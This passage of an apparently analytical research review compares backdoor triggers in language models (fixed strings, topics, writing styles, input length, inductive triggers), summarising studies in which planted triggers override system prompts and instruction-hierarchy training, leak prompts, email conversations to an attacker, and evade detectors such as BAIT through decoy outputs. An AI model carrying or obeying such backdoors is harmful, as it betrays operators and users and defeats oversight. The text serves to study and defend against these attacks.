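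*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) tested whether people notice a trigger by asking participants to pick the one text out of five that contained one. They found an out-of-place trigger sentence up to 97% of the time. After the attackers rewrote the sentences to fit their surroundings, the rate fell to 44% for one backdoor and 24% for another, compared with 20% for guessing. But people who notice a trigger may not ignore it. None of these studies gave people and a backdoored model the same triggered prompts, so the contrast between people and models is an explanation of why overrides look strange, not a measured result.

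A closer human parallel might be a clerk who has agreed on a code word with an accomplice. The word means nothing to anyone else, and a notice telling staff to ignore odd remarks from customers wouldn't change what it means to the clerk. Unlike the model, though, the clerk knows about the arrangement and could report it.

### A trigger against instruction-hierarchy training

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to rank the operator's and user's instructions above any it finds in data. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues tested whether a planted trigger could defeat this training and found that it mostly could.

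This trigger surrounds an injected instruction and marks it as the one to follow. The model still has to interpret that instruction as a request, so the trigger replaces only the last step, choosing between competing requests.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three open models, Llama3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, on 100,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned. Each poisoned example contained two competing instructions, both harmless, and a response that carried out only the one marked with the trigger. To simulate a developer unaware of the trigger, they then trained each model on about 20,000 more examples, using one of two methods. StruQ trains the model to answer the user's instruction when another instruction is hidden in the data. SecAlign applies preference training to similar inputs, with the answer to the user's instruction as the preferred response and the answer to the hidden one as the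 rejected response.

In the main test, the user asked a question about a document that contained an injected order to output only the address of a phishing site. Chen and colleagues compared the trigger with five kinds of hand-written injection. For example, one tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and another adds a fake answer so that the user's question seems already answered. The table gives the most successful of the five for each model, across 500 questions.

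| Model | StruQ: best hand-written injection | StruQ: with trigger | SecAlign: best hand-written injection | SecAlign: with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 25.2% | 100% | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.0% | 96.4% | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 39.4% | 100% | 0% | 98.2% |

SecAlign blocked nearly all hand-written injections but had almost no effect on triggered ones. Based on the small model, this may be because the training examples in both methods contain hidden instructions but no trigger. They would teach the model to discount hidden instructions in general without changing the weight it gives the trigger. Chen and colleagues didn't look inside the models to check this.

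Defences that only change the wording of the prompt did even worse. One repeated the user's question after the document, one warned the model about attacks, and one told it not to follow any instructions in the document. The trigger succeeded in every phishing test under all three. On Llama, telling the model not to follow instructions in the document also raised the success rate of the simplest kind of hand-written injection from 26% to 71%.

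The scoring in these tests only checked whether the attacker's output appeared, so a model could count as hijacked and still answer the user. Chen and colleagues also counted how often the response answered the original question when no defence was used. With no attack, the models answered it at least 99% of the time. With the strongest hand-written injections, between about 6% and 21% of responses still did, depending on the model. With the trigger, the marked instruction in practice replaced the user's, as only one response in 160 answered the original question for Qwen and none did for the other two models.

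The rule also applied to instructions unrelated to phishing. In one test, the injected instructions were simple factual questions, and the models answered 90% to 99% of them after StruQ or SecAlign. This result would be expected if the models had learned to obey any marked instruction.

### Where the override weakened

In another test, the injected instruction asked for an advertisement for Amazon. The trigger worked every time on all three models under both methods, except on Mistral under SecAlign, where its success rate fell to 50%. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of the SecAlign examples resembled requests for advertisements, and that something about Mistral also contributed. If so, further training can weaken a trigger even when the training data doesn't contain it, provided the data includes something similar enough to the triggered task.

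The amount of poison also mattered. On the phishing test with Qwen, poisoning 0.5% of the fine-tuning data worked about as well as poisoning 2%. At 0.1%, which is 100 examples, the success rate fell to about 70% without a defence and about 7% with StruQ. This may hardly be a backdoor, though Chen and colleagues treat it as a weaker version of the same one. The simplest hand-written injection, which has no trigger, did better on Qwen, succeeding 96% of the time without a defence and 14% with StruQ. Most of the 70% could therefore come from Qwen's ordinary tendency to obey injected text. Because undefended Qwen obeys almost any injection on this test, only the results with defences are strong evidence of a backdoor.

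In the hardest test, the system prompt contained a secret password and an order never to reveal it. The injected instruction was to reveal the password, so the model could follow the trigger only by disobeying the operator.

| Model | StruQ: best hand-written injection | StruQ: with trigger | SecAlign: best hand-written injection | SecAlign: with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 18% | 74% | 10% | 61% |
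| Mistral-7B | 27% | 89% | 56% | 63% |
| Llama3-8B | 32% | 82% | 12% | 59% |

The trigger still worked in most cases, but much less reliably than on the phishing test. The instruction to keep the password secret may have suppressed some of the responses, or the models may have failed to work out the password. Mistral with SecAlign already leaked the password more than half the time without the trigger, and the trigger raised that rate by only about 8 percentage points, so we can learn little about backdoors from that result.

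A trigger may also fail to override a model's safety training. Chen and colleagues placed the trigger around an instruction to begin the response with an insult. Qwen obeyed, but Llama refused and politely suggested another way to start the conversation. The researchers think this is because Llama's developers had given it safety training, which the poisoned examples, all harmless, did not undo. One response from each model can't establish that, but it makes sense that a trigger that raises an instruction's priority would not stop the model from refusing an instruction it would also refuse from a user.

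Chen and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor. Filters that look for unusually unpredictable training examples failed because the poisoned inputs were, on average, more predictable than the clean ones. The researchers also blended the backdoored weights with those of the clean pretrained model and fine-tuned the result on clean data. This reduced the phishing attack's success rate to 0% on Llama, but left it at 37% on Mistral and 71% on Qwen. The advertisement attack still worked at least half the time on all three. The poisoning lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by no more than half a point, so a developer would have had little reason to suspect anything.

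These findings cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two published methods. OpenAI researchers proposed another instruction-hierarchy method in 2024, but Chen and colleagues couldn't test it because its training data isn't public. Companies' current models are much larger and get far more than 20,000 examples of this kind of training.

### Triggers that disable a system prompt

Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *ASPIRER*, designed a trigger to override the system prompt as a whole. In their scenario, one company publishes a model with a backdoor. A second company, unaware of the backdoor, fine-tunes the model for a product and uses system prompts to limit what it does. A dishonest user buys the trigger from the first company and puts it in an ordinary message to get around those limits. The trigger is three or four short strings, which the user scatters through the message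 in a set order.

For example, a system prompt may restrict a model to tutoring in mathematics. If a user asks how to start a vegetable garden on a balcony, the model explains that this is outside its expertise. If the same question contains the trigger, the model gives gardening advice. The question could be about anything, so the attacker can't write the answers in advance. The backdoor therefore has to change how the model treats the system prompt without changing its other abilities. *ASPIRER* describes the goal as teaching the model to "act contrary to the system prompt".

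The fullest results are in *System Prompt Hijacking via Permutation Triggers in LLM Supply Chains* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the work. The researchers collected 46 system prompts and used the 25 for education and entertainment to plant the backdoor. They used the other 21 for the second company's fine-tuning and for the final test. The backdoor therefore had to work with system prompts the attacker had never used, on a model that had just been fine-tuned to obey them. For comparison, they also tried putting a plain sentence before the request, telling the model to ignore the system prompt and do whatever the user asked. The table shows how often this sentence and a three-part trigger each got an answer to a question that the system prompt ruled out.

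| Model | With trigger | With a written order to ignore the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| Neural-chat | 89.1% | 5.2% |
| Gemma | 98.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2 | 92.0% | 9.4% |
| Phi | 88.1% | 3.1% |

The two columns fit the idea that a trigger and a written instruction affect the output in different ways, even though both are meant to produce the same result. The model weighs the instruction, which states that result openly, against the system prompt and nearly always rejects it. The trigger nearly always works, although its text doesn't state the result.

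The comparison somewhat favors the trigger, though. The written order was a single crude sentence, and a skilled user would try many others. The order also had to overcome the fine-tuning, which had trained the models to decline questions outside their role. Even so, in one version of the experiment with a four-part trigger, Llama-2 followed the written order 20% of the time, while the trigger worked 82% of the time.

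In a second experiment, the system prompts forbade unethical output and the requests were harmful. After the second company's fine-tuning, three-part triggers succeeded in 84% to 100% of cases across the five models, while the written order never succeeded. The attackers in this experiment had included harmful answers in the poisoned data. Chen and colleagues included none in theirs, which may explain why their trigger failed to make Llama produce an insult.

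In some runs, the second company's fine-tuning made the trigger more effective. For Neural-chat with a four-part trigger, success in the ethics experiment rose from 82% to 87%. Yan and colleagues argue that fine-tuning disturbs the backdoor less than it disturbs obedience to the system prompt, because the backdoor is simpler. The backdoor has the model always answer, regardless of context, whereas obeying a system prompt requires it to decide whether each new question falls within its role. The rises are small and could partly be chance, and Yan and colleagues don't test this explanation separately.

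That explanation also describes a different backdoor from the one in *ASPIRER*. To act contrary to its system prompt, a model has to read the prompt and work out the opposite, whereas a model that always answers can ignore it. The two experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities, because every system prompt in them required a refusal and every successful attack produced an answer. A system prompt that required replies in rhyme would be a better test. If the trigger reverses instructions, the model should switch to prose, but if it only makes the model answer, the reply should still rhyme. "Always answering" is the simpler account, and it would mean that the trigger overrides the decision whether to answer and perhaps none of the system prompt's other effects.

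*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) also compares a trigger with a written request, this time for a backdoor introduced during pretraining. The backdoor makes a model repeat its prompt, which would let an attacker steal a company's private instructions. The researchers measured the largest share of each prompt revealed in any of ten responses. Above 1 billion parameters, backdoored models leaked more in response to the trigger than clean models did in response to a request that researchers had written to extract the prompt. The smallest backdoored model, with 604 million parameters, leaked slightly less than its clean counterpart. The prompts were ordinary tasks with no instruction to keep them secret, so the result shows that a trigger can be more effective than a request, but not that it can override an instruction to keep the prompt secret.

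### Why rewording the prompt does not help

Early research on backdoors in language models dealt mainly with classifiers that did one task and always received input in the same form. Users of a general-purpose model, however, write their own prompts. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) were among the first to treat this variation in prompts as the central difficulty. They required a backdoor to work with every reasonable prompt for the chosen task while affecting other tasks as little as possible.

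In one study, researchers tested backdoors in models that learn a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. For film reviews, they planted a backdoor using one prompt format and then tested it with 12 others. Some of these asked whether the reviewer would recommend the film, and others asked for a rating of 0 or 5 stars, so the backdoor had to produce "negative", "bad", "no" or "0" depending on the format. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with each of the 12 formats. Smaller models were less consistent. The trigger had evidently become attached to the idea of a bad review, not just to one output word.

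The results varied more for three other tasks: sorting news stories, questions and encyclopaedia entries. When each task was tested in one new format, the attack succeeded 59% to 100% of the time on GPT-J and 2% to 62% of the time on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Success also depended on the training method. With ordinary fine-tuning on the poisoned examples, the backdoor sometimes worked only in the format that the attackers had used. In 2023, attackers therefore could not assume that a backdoor would work across prompts.

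Kandpal and colleagues found that the prompt formats that gave the most accurate answers on clean reviews also tended to give the highest attack success rates. This is probably because the backdoor depends on the model recognising the task, so a prompt that makes the task clearer also makes the backdoor more effective. They could not find a successful defence that relied on the prompt alone, but with access to the weights, as few as 500 steps of further training on ordinary text were enough. In one model, this lowered the attack success rate from 97% to 13% with web text and to 6%, the rate before poisoning, with books.

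One kind of prompt did weaken the backdoor. Kandpal and colleagues inserted the trigger into the solved examples but kept the correct answers, so the prompt contained evidence that the trigger was unrelated to the verdict. The attack success rate fell as more of the examples contained the trigger. In terms of the small model, these examples supplied some of the missing *g* because they acted on the trigger's effect, whereas a general instruction would only have opposed the result. A prompt can therefore affect the planted rule, at least in models of this kind.

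The defence works only if whoever writes the prompt already knows the trigger. It was also less effective in larger models, which Kandpal and colleagues take as a sign that those models rely more on their training and less on the prompt. However, the largest model they tested had 6 billion parameters, and none had been trained to follow instructions the way today's chat models are. A current model might respond better to a warning that names the trigger, or it might follow the planted rule even more consistently. Researchers could test this by planting the same backdoor in chat models of several sizes and comparing three prompts: one with no warning, one with a general order to ignore odd strings, and one that names the trigger.

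## How contextual triggers behave differently

A model only has to recognise a string to respond to a fixed trigger such as "velm-40". If the attacker instead wants German replies whenever a user asks about elections, the model has to judge what each question means, and the backdoor depends on that judgement. "Who counts the postal votes in Ohio?" is about an election but doesn't contain the word, while a question about job candidates uses some of the same vocabulary without being about an election. Triggers based on dates or situations raise the same problem. For example, a prompt can give the year in digits, in words, or only through the events it mentions.

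In the small model from the earlier sections, the trigger feature *t* was either 1 or 0. For a contextual trigger, it makes more sense to use a number *q* between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the model's internal values indicate that the condition holds:

*p* = σ(*c* + *v q*)

*q* might be near 1 for a question about a general election, near 0 for a recipe, and somewhere in between for a question about a vote at a tennis club. If *c* is −5 and *v* is 10, the planted behaviour appears 99% of the time when *q* is 1, half the time when it is 0.5, and about 5% of the time when it is 0.2. Strings that resemble a fixed trigger can also produce the behaviour some of the time, because they share some of its tokens. But people rarely type "velm-41" by chance, while they often ask about votes and committees.

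If contextual triggers work like this, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning should have little effect on whether the backdoor activates. People should also activate it fairly often without knowing it exists.

### Setting off a backdoor by accident

An ordinary request can activate a backdoor because it really meets the attacker's condition, or because the model wrongly treats it as if it did. Let *r* be the share of ordinary requests that meet the condition, *h* the rate at which the planted behaviour appears on those, and *f* the rate at which it appears on all the others. The share of ordinary requests that activate the backdoor is then

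*r h* + (1 − *r*) *f*

Suppose 2% of the requests to a chatbot are about elections, and a backdoor triggered by that topic activates on 95% of them and on 0.5% of all other requests. Out of a million requests, 19,000 about elections activate the backdoor, and another 4,900 activate it by mistake. If the trigger were an invented string, practically no requests would contain it, so only the mistaken activations would remain.

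An attacker may want a high *r*. In the scenario that Das and colleagues study, the attacker wants biased answers to reach everyone who asks about a chosen politician, and those people don't know that their questions contain a trigger. An operator who routinely puts the date in the system prompt would activate Pallakonda and colleagues' credential-stealing backdoor for every user throughout 2026. An attacker who wants to choose the victim and the moment is better off with a string that nobody else types. A high *r* also makes people more likely to notice the behaviour.

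Ordinary words can cause accidental activation too. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) tested several trigger words for a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests. Rare strings such as "cf" worked well and had little effect on other prompts, but with "here" as the trigger, the model often complied even when nobody had added it. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, a backdoor triggered by one ordinary keyword activated on about 1% of 5,000 general queries. When the trigger combined two keywords, the rate fell to 0.2–0.3%, and the backdoor still worked on more than 94% of triggered queries.

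In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared fixed text with writing styles as triggers. Although a style isn't a contextual trigger, the model still has to judge the text as a whole to detect it, and an ordinary writer can match it by chance. They fine-tuned four open models on general instructions so that a trigger made them add a line promoting a website. They then tested the models on 200 customer-support tickets, a kind of text not used to plant the backdoor. The table gives the average success rate across the four models, and the lowest and highest rates at which a model added the line when answering an unmodified ticket.

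| Trigger | Average attack success rate | Accidental activation, lowest model | Accidental activation, highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word | 96% | 1% | 6.5% |
| Fixed sentence | 96% | 0% | 36.5% |
| Biblical style | 99% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Shakespearean style | 97% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Legal style | 92.5% | 11% | 73.5% |
| Rewriting by ChatGPT | 85% | 15% | 97.5% |

The legal style may have had such a high rate of accidental activation because many customers write formally, whereas few write like the Bible. The rewriting by ChatGPT shows how much this rate depends on where the model is used. On general instructions like those in training, the highest accidental rate for any of the four models was 11.5%, but on the tickets, three of the four added the line more than 70% of the time. An attacker who tests a style on one kind of text could therefore badly misjudge how visible the backdoor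 will be on another.

The results for the fixed sentence don't fit a simple contrast between strings and styles. Customers would hardly write "I watched this 3D movie" in a support ticket, yet one model added the backdoor's line to more than a third of its answers. On general instructions, the same model's accidental rate was only 1.5% after standard fine-tuning, but it rose to 19.5% when Wei and colleagues added a term to the training objective to make the backdoor more reliable. A rare string keeps *r* low, but *f* also depends on how the attacker trains the model.

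### Whether rewording disables the trigger

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful answer can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) tested whether a phrase in the prompt could confine that behaviour. Saxena fine-tuned three open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on bad medical advice. Each training prompt ended with a request to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. The models then answered eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as world leader, and GPT-4o scored the answers.

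When the training prompts contained no such request, 9.5–23.5% of the answers were misaligned. When the prompts contained it, 12.2–22.8% of answers were misaligned for questions that repeated the request, and 0–1% for questions that left it out.

The models learned this separation without any harmless examples, which is surprising given the evidence that clean examples help confine a backdoor to its trigger. The small model may explain why. The request's weight grows fastest and accounts for most of the behaviour because the request appears in every training example, while any particular medical term appears in only some. The separation was less complete for risky financial advice, where the models gave misaligned answers to 6–16% of questions without the request and 21–40% with it.

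Saxena then changed the wording of the request for one model, Qwen 2.5 14B. The original request produced misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, a close paraphrase 11.2%, and a vaguer version 10.0%, compared with under 0.2% without a request. In another experiment, the training prompts told the model to start its answer with "it looks like a duck". That phrase produced misaligned answers 17.5% of the time. Variants about quacking like a duck, walking like a duck, and probably being a duck produced them 23.8%, 17.5% and 15.0% of the time, respectively.

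Saxena concludes that the model responds to the trigger's meaning rather than its surface form. The results fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because every reworded request still named both tags and every new phrase still contained "duck". A model that had learned to react to those words would produce much the same figures. Paraphrasing the tag request also halved the effect, so exact wording clearly mattered. The higher rate for the quacking duck may be due to chance. All the duck figures are multiples of 1.25 percentage points, which is consistent with 80 answers per phrase. If that was the number, the difference is 19 misaligned answers against 14.

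Two further prompts would help show whether the model responds to the meaning of the request or to its wording. The first would ask for the same format without using the words, for example by requesting a marker at each end of the answer. The second would mention the tags in a question about web design without asking the model to use them. If the model responds to meaning, only the first prompt should produce misaligned answers.

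Someone could activate this backdoor by accident. Developers often ask for tags around an answer so that a program can extract it, and they wouldn't need to use the exact sentence from the training data.

### Triggers that never appear in the poisoned data

In all the attacks described so far, the attacker puts the trigger in the training examples. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025; abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security, *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, 2026), Betley, Cocola and colleagues found that this isn't always necessary. They fine-tuned a model on benevolent goals that match those of the good Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it took on the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film.

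Betley and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor, because the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising. According to a passage from the paper quoted by one of the blog's readers, the fine-tuning data contains only benign examples and doesn't include the trigger.

The connection probably comes from pretraining. The first film came out in 1984 and is partly set in that year, and a large language model's pretraining data will include a great deal about both films. The fine-tuning may have taught the model to play the character, while the year determined which version it played. An invented string couldn't work like this, because the model has no earlier associations with it for the fine-tuning to build on. A short string can work if it already has a meaning. The same reader quotes a figure label about a model that acts like Donald Trump, the 45th president, in response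 to "45", although that number wasn't in the fine-tuning data either.

Searching the fine-tuning data for a suspicious string, or for examples of the harmful behaviour, would find nothing. This is a bigger difference from an ordinary fixed trigger than a few points of attack success. The earlier calculation doesn't apply, because it depends on how many examples contain the trigger, and none do. A developer might even create such a backdoor accidentally, by fine-tuning a model on an admirable character with a darker history. However, these demonstrations use well-known characters, and they provide little evidence of how easily an attacker could produce a chosen behaviour under a chosen condition.

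### Words and topics compared directly

Das and colleagues compared topic triggers with word triggers in more than 1,000 evaluations, mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their backdoors made the model hostile or favourable towards abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. A topic trigger consisted of the topic alone, while a word trigger combined the topic with one or more chosen words, such as "truck" or "balance". The words were therefore not meant to work in every context.

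Another model rated the answers for negativity from 0 to 1, and the original Llama scored 0.13. Attempts to make it more favourable lowered the score to 0.10 at best, probably because its answers were already positive. The table therefore covers only the hostile backdoors, with scores averaged over the three topics and four poison rates from 5% to 100%.

CBA spreads several trigger words through the prompt, and EmbedX changes how the model represents the trigger words internally. VPI, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO) all use the topic as the trigger. The table also covers two defences, CROW and CleanGen. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal values change more smoothly from layer to layer. CleanGen runs a second model alongside the suspect model and replaces tokens to which the suspect model assigns unusually high probability. The last column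 gives accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which the original model scored 0.46.

| Trigger | Method | Negativity, no defence | Negativity after CROW | Negativity after CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | CBA | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Words | EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Topic | VPI | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Topic | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
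| Topic | DPO | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better at producing hostility. I doubt the trigger is the main reason. VPI scored by far the highest, but it was the only method trained on answers from GPT-4, a more capable model than Llama, whose own answers were used for the others. Das and colleagues themselves suggest that the better data explains VPI's success. Without that advantage, supervised fine-tuning with a topic trigger scored no higher than the word triggers.

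DPO's score depends heavily on the Biden models. Before any defence, three of the four Biden models scored between 0.19 and 0.23 on MMLU, which is no better than guessing among four options. Training had damaged them badly, and that damage may account for some of their apparent hostility. Without the Biden results, DPO averages 0.23 and both word-trigger methods average 0.22.

The amount of clean data mattered more than the table suggests. For supervised fine-tuning on a topic, average negativity was only 0.14 when 5% to 50% of the training data was poisoned, so the attack had almost no effect. It rose to 0.42 when all the data was poisoned and no clean examples remained to teach the model to stay neutral about other subjects. Das and colleagues measured negativity only on the three target topics, so the models may have become hostile in general. The study can't show which kind of trigger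 causes more accidental activation, because it tested neither other topics nor the target topics without the trigger words.

### Whether contextual backdoors are harder to remove

Before running their experiments, Das and colleagues expected topic-triggered backdoors to be harder to remove than word-triggered ones. They reasoned that a trigger word would mostly change the weights related to that word, while a topic would require broader changes. Removing a topic-triggered backdoor should therefore do more harm to the model's other abilities.

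CROW had no effect on VPI's average hostility, as this prediction suggests. But it eliminated hostility in the supervised fine-tuning models, which had the same trigger topics. CROW lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, most for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but VPI lost no more than the word-trigger methods did. The differences among the topic-triggered models are larger than any consistent gap between topic and word triggers, so the training method and data probably mattered more than the type of trigger.

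CleanGen returned every method to about the original level, with almost no loss on MMLU. However, the second model in this test was the original Llama, without a backdoor, and a defender who had that model could use it instead.

Defences that look for odd words in the input work better against some types of trigger than others. Wei and colleagues tested ONION, a filter that flags words that make the surrounding text less predictable. It flagged about 80% of inputs with a fixed trigger word, 8–10% of those with a fixed sentence, and almost none of those where the trigger was a biblical or legal style. It also flagged 1.5–3% of clean inputs. They then tested BAIT, which searches for an output the model is unusually likely to produce and doesn't need to find the trigger. BAIT identified the attacker's chosen output in 80% of models with a word trigger, 82.5% of those with the biblical style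 and 92.5% of those with the legal style. To evade BAIT, the attackers had to disguise the output. They added a harmless fixed sentence to every training answer as a decoy, which cut BAIT's average detection rate from 91% to 32%.

### Input length as a trigger

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor triggered by the length of the input rather than by a string or a meaning. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has to represent the position of each token to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The model therefore has information about length whatever the text is about.

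In the basic attack, a model that sorts news stories into four categories gives the attacker's chosen category when the input reaches a set number of tokens. The researchers tested this on four open models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters, and also made versions that respond to a range of lengths or to one exact length. The attack success rate was above 96% in every case. A clean model scores about 25% because it gives the attacker's category to the stories that belong there. In a test with less poisoned data, 90 examples gave an average success rate of 91%.

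To check that the model used length, Wen and colleagues took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the threshold of 90, and changed only the position numbers that the model received. When they tripled the spacing between positions, every short input activated the backdoor. Shifting all the positions by the same amount had no effect, nor did padding the input with blank tokens that the model ignores. The backdoor therefore depends on how far apart the tokens' position numbers are.

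Input length can serve as a trigger and, like a context-independent trigger, works with any topic or request. But every input has a length, so people can activate the backdoor without adding anything unusual. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that emails the conversation to the attacker once the conversation gets long enough. The model produced the email command in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700 tokens, and 78% of those above 700 tokens. In the longest group, the email contained the real conversation 75% of the time, judging by its first 30 tokens. That group had only 32 conversations, and the researchers call the attack a proof of concept. In another version, the backdoor made a model reveal its system prompt, and it worked on prompts the model had never seen, including strings of random characters.

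The trigger took effect gradually around its threshold, as the small model with *q* would predict. The backdoor that reveals the system prompt had a threshold of 64 tokens, but it worked 15% of the time at 60 tokens and 55% at 63, and did not reach 100% until 67.

Ordinary training data can also contradict a length trigger, since many clean examples are long. When Wen and colleagues added 20 clean examples that met the trigger condition, the attack's success rate was about 97–98%, both for an exact length and for any length above a threshold. With 100 such examples, it fell to 78% for the exact length but only to 95% for the threshold. Wen and colleagues suggest that a threshold is more robust because the model can learn it from many different lengths.

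In one experiment, a backdoor was supposed to activate only if the input began with "cf" and was also long enough. After ordinary training, the model often responded to "cf" in short inputs as well, even though the data included 300 examples showing that it shouldn't. The string was easier to learn, and the model partly ignored the length condition. Wen and colleagues corrected this by training on more examples close to the length threshold. This experiment is better evidence that models favour a distinctive string than any comparison between separate studies, though it compared the string with length and not with a topic.

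The length backdoor was hard to detect with defences that look for suspicious words. ONION reduced its success rate only to 90.5%, and only because deleting words made some inputs too short to activate the backdoor. BAIT, which had worked well against Wei and colleagues' style triggers, missed it. STRIP, which mixes other text into an input and checks whether the answer stays the same, detected it only when the added text pushed the input past the length threshold. Wen and colleagues point out that a defender who suspects a length trigger can test for it by changing a prompt's length but not its meaning.

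In another test, a model given the prompt-revealing backdoor through coding data was then fine-tuned to classify news. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, and the model classified news almost exactly as well as one that had never had a backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%). But no model with a fixed-string backdoor went through the same fine-tuning, so this result can't show whether a length trigger is more or less persistent than a fixed string.

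### Which differences have good evidence

The best-supported difference is that people can set off a contextual backdoor without knowing it. This follows almost directly from the definition of a contextual trigger, and the long conversations in *MetaBackdoor* show that it can happen even when the trigger has nothing to do with meaning. Contextual triggers don't always cause more accidental activation than fixed ones, because a rare condition may hardly ever occur, while a backdoor badly trained on a fixed sentence can affect a third of ordinary inputs.

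There is less evidence on whether contextual triggers survive paraphrase. Saxena's rewordings of a topic trigger kept the most distinctive words, and Kumar's date trigger always appeared in the same line of text, so the models in both cases may have responded to particular words rather than to meaning. A topic trigger can still reasonably be expected to survive rewording, since people can ask about a topic in endless ways. The inductive backdoors are stronger evidence that models can use a trigger's meaning, because the fine-tuning data contained no trigger wording to memorise.

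The claim that contextual backdoors are harder to remove is still mostly an assumption. To test it, researchers would need to plant the same behaviour in copies of one model, using a fixed string as the trigger in some and a topic in others, with the same number of poisoned and clean examples. They could then measure how often nearby topics activate the backdoor by accident, try paraphrases that share no distinctive words with the training data, and give every copy the same further training to see which backdoors survive.

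## How exactly a trigger must match and how often it fires

Experiments that alter triggers mostly contradict the common claim that a fixed trigger, like a password, fails if a single character changes. A language model breaks its input into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers, without checking for an exact match, so a string that shares some of the trigger's tokens often has some of its effect. One wrong character may replace a single token or change how the whole string is split, so the number of wrong characters is a poor guide to whether the trigger will still work.

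### Removing letters from a trigger

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the claim almost directly in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They backdoored two chat models to answer harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger, then cut letters from either end of the trigger. The table gives attack success rates for versions of the trigger "BadMagic".

| String in the prompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
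|---|---|---|
| BadMagic | 70% | 50% |
| BadMagi | 40% | 42% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| Bad | 34% | 26% |
| adMagic | 48% | 16% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |

The trigger still worked about 40% of the time on both models without its last letter. On Llama, removing two letters reduced its success rate less than removing one, perhaps because "BadMag" splits into tokens more like the original's.

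Each rate comes from only 50 prompts, so the rates near 70% have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The tests also didn't include prompts without a trigger. The fragment "gic" worked 32% of the time on Llama, but that model may have answered about a third of harmful requests whatever the prompt contained. On Qwen, "gic" worked only 6% of the time, which suggests that Qwen rarely complied without a trigger and that most of the 42% for "BadMagi" probably comes from the backdoor.

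Removing the first letter of one trigger cut its success on Qwen from 50% to 16%, so Li and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a trigger's effect hardly depends on its exact form. Their results with another trigger, "Current year: 2024", support that conclusion better. Without the year, "Current year:" worked 58% of the time on Llama and 60% on Qwen, compared with 66% and 58% for the full phrase. Both models had apparently learned to respond to the label more than to the date.

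*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes similar tolerance in a model that controls a robot using images and written instructions. The backdoor needs both a tag in the instruction and a condition in the robot's state. When the condition held, the trained tag "[DISRUPT]" made the robot fail its task 67% of the time, and lowercase and spaced versions did so 69% of the time. Two other tags, "[KEY]" and "[STOP]", worked 48% and 32% of the time, but ordinary wording such as "attack now" never worked. The model had evidently learned something about the bracketed format but nothing about the meaning of the word inside it.

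### One RFC citation and its neighbours

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied what a model learns from one fixed phrase. Lelle trained low-rank adapters that make a model classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections. The poisoned examples were injections that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" but were labeled harmless. (RFCs are numbered documents, many of which define internet standards.) Anyone who knew the phrase could then get an injection past the classifier.

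Most of the experiments used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. After training on 546 clean and 25 poisoned examples, it passed all 60 injections in the test set when the trigger came first. It still labelled 95.7% of ordinary test prompts correctly, the same share as an adapter trained without poison. The attack needed fewer examples on a larger model from the same family.

| Poisoned examples | Attack success, Qwen 1.5B | Attack success, Qwen 7B |
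|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

The figures for 15 and 20 examples on the smaller model, and for 5 to 15 on the larger one, are averages of three training runs. The others are from single runs, but the smaller model also averaged 92% with 23 examples and 94% with 24, so its 100% is unlikely to be a fluke. Between 15 and 23 examples, the outcome depended heavily on chance. With 22, success averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Halving the adapter's rank, which limits how complex its changes to the model can be, reduced success with 25 poisoned examples to 53%.

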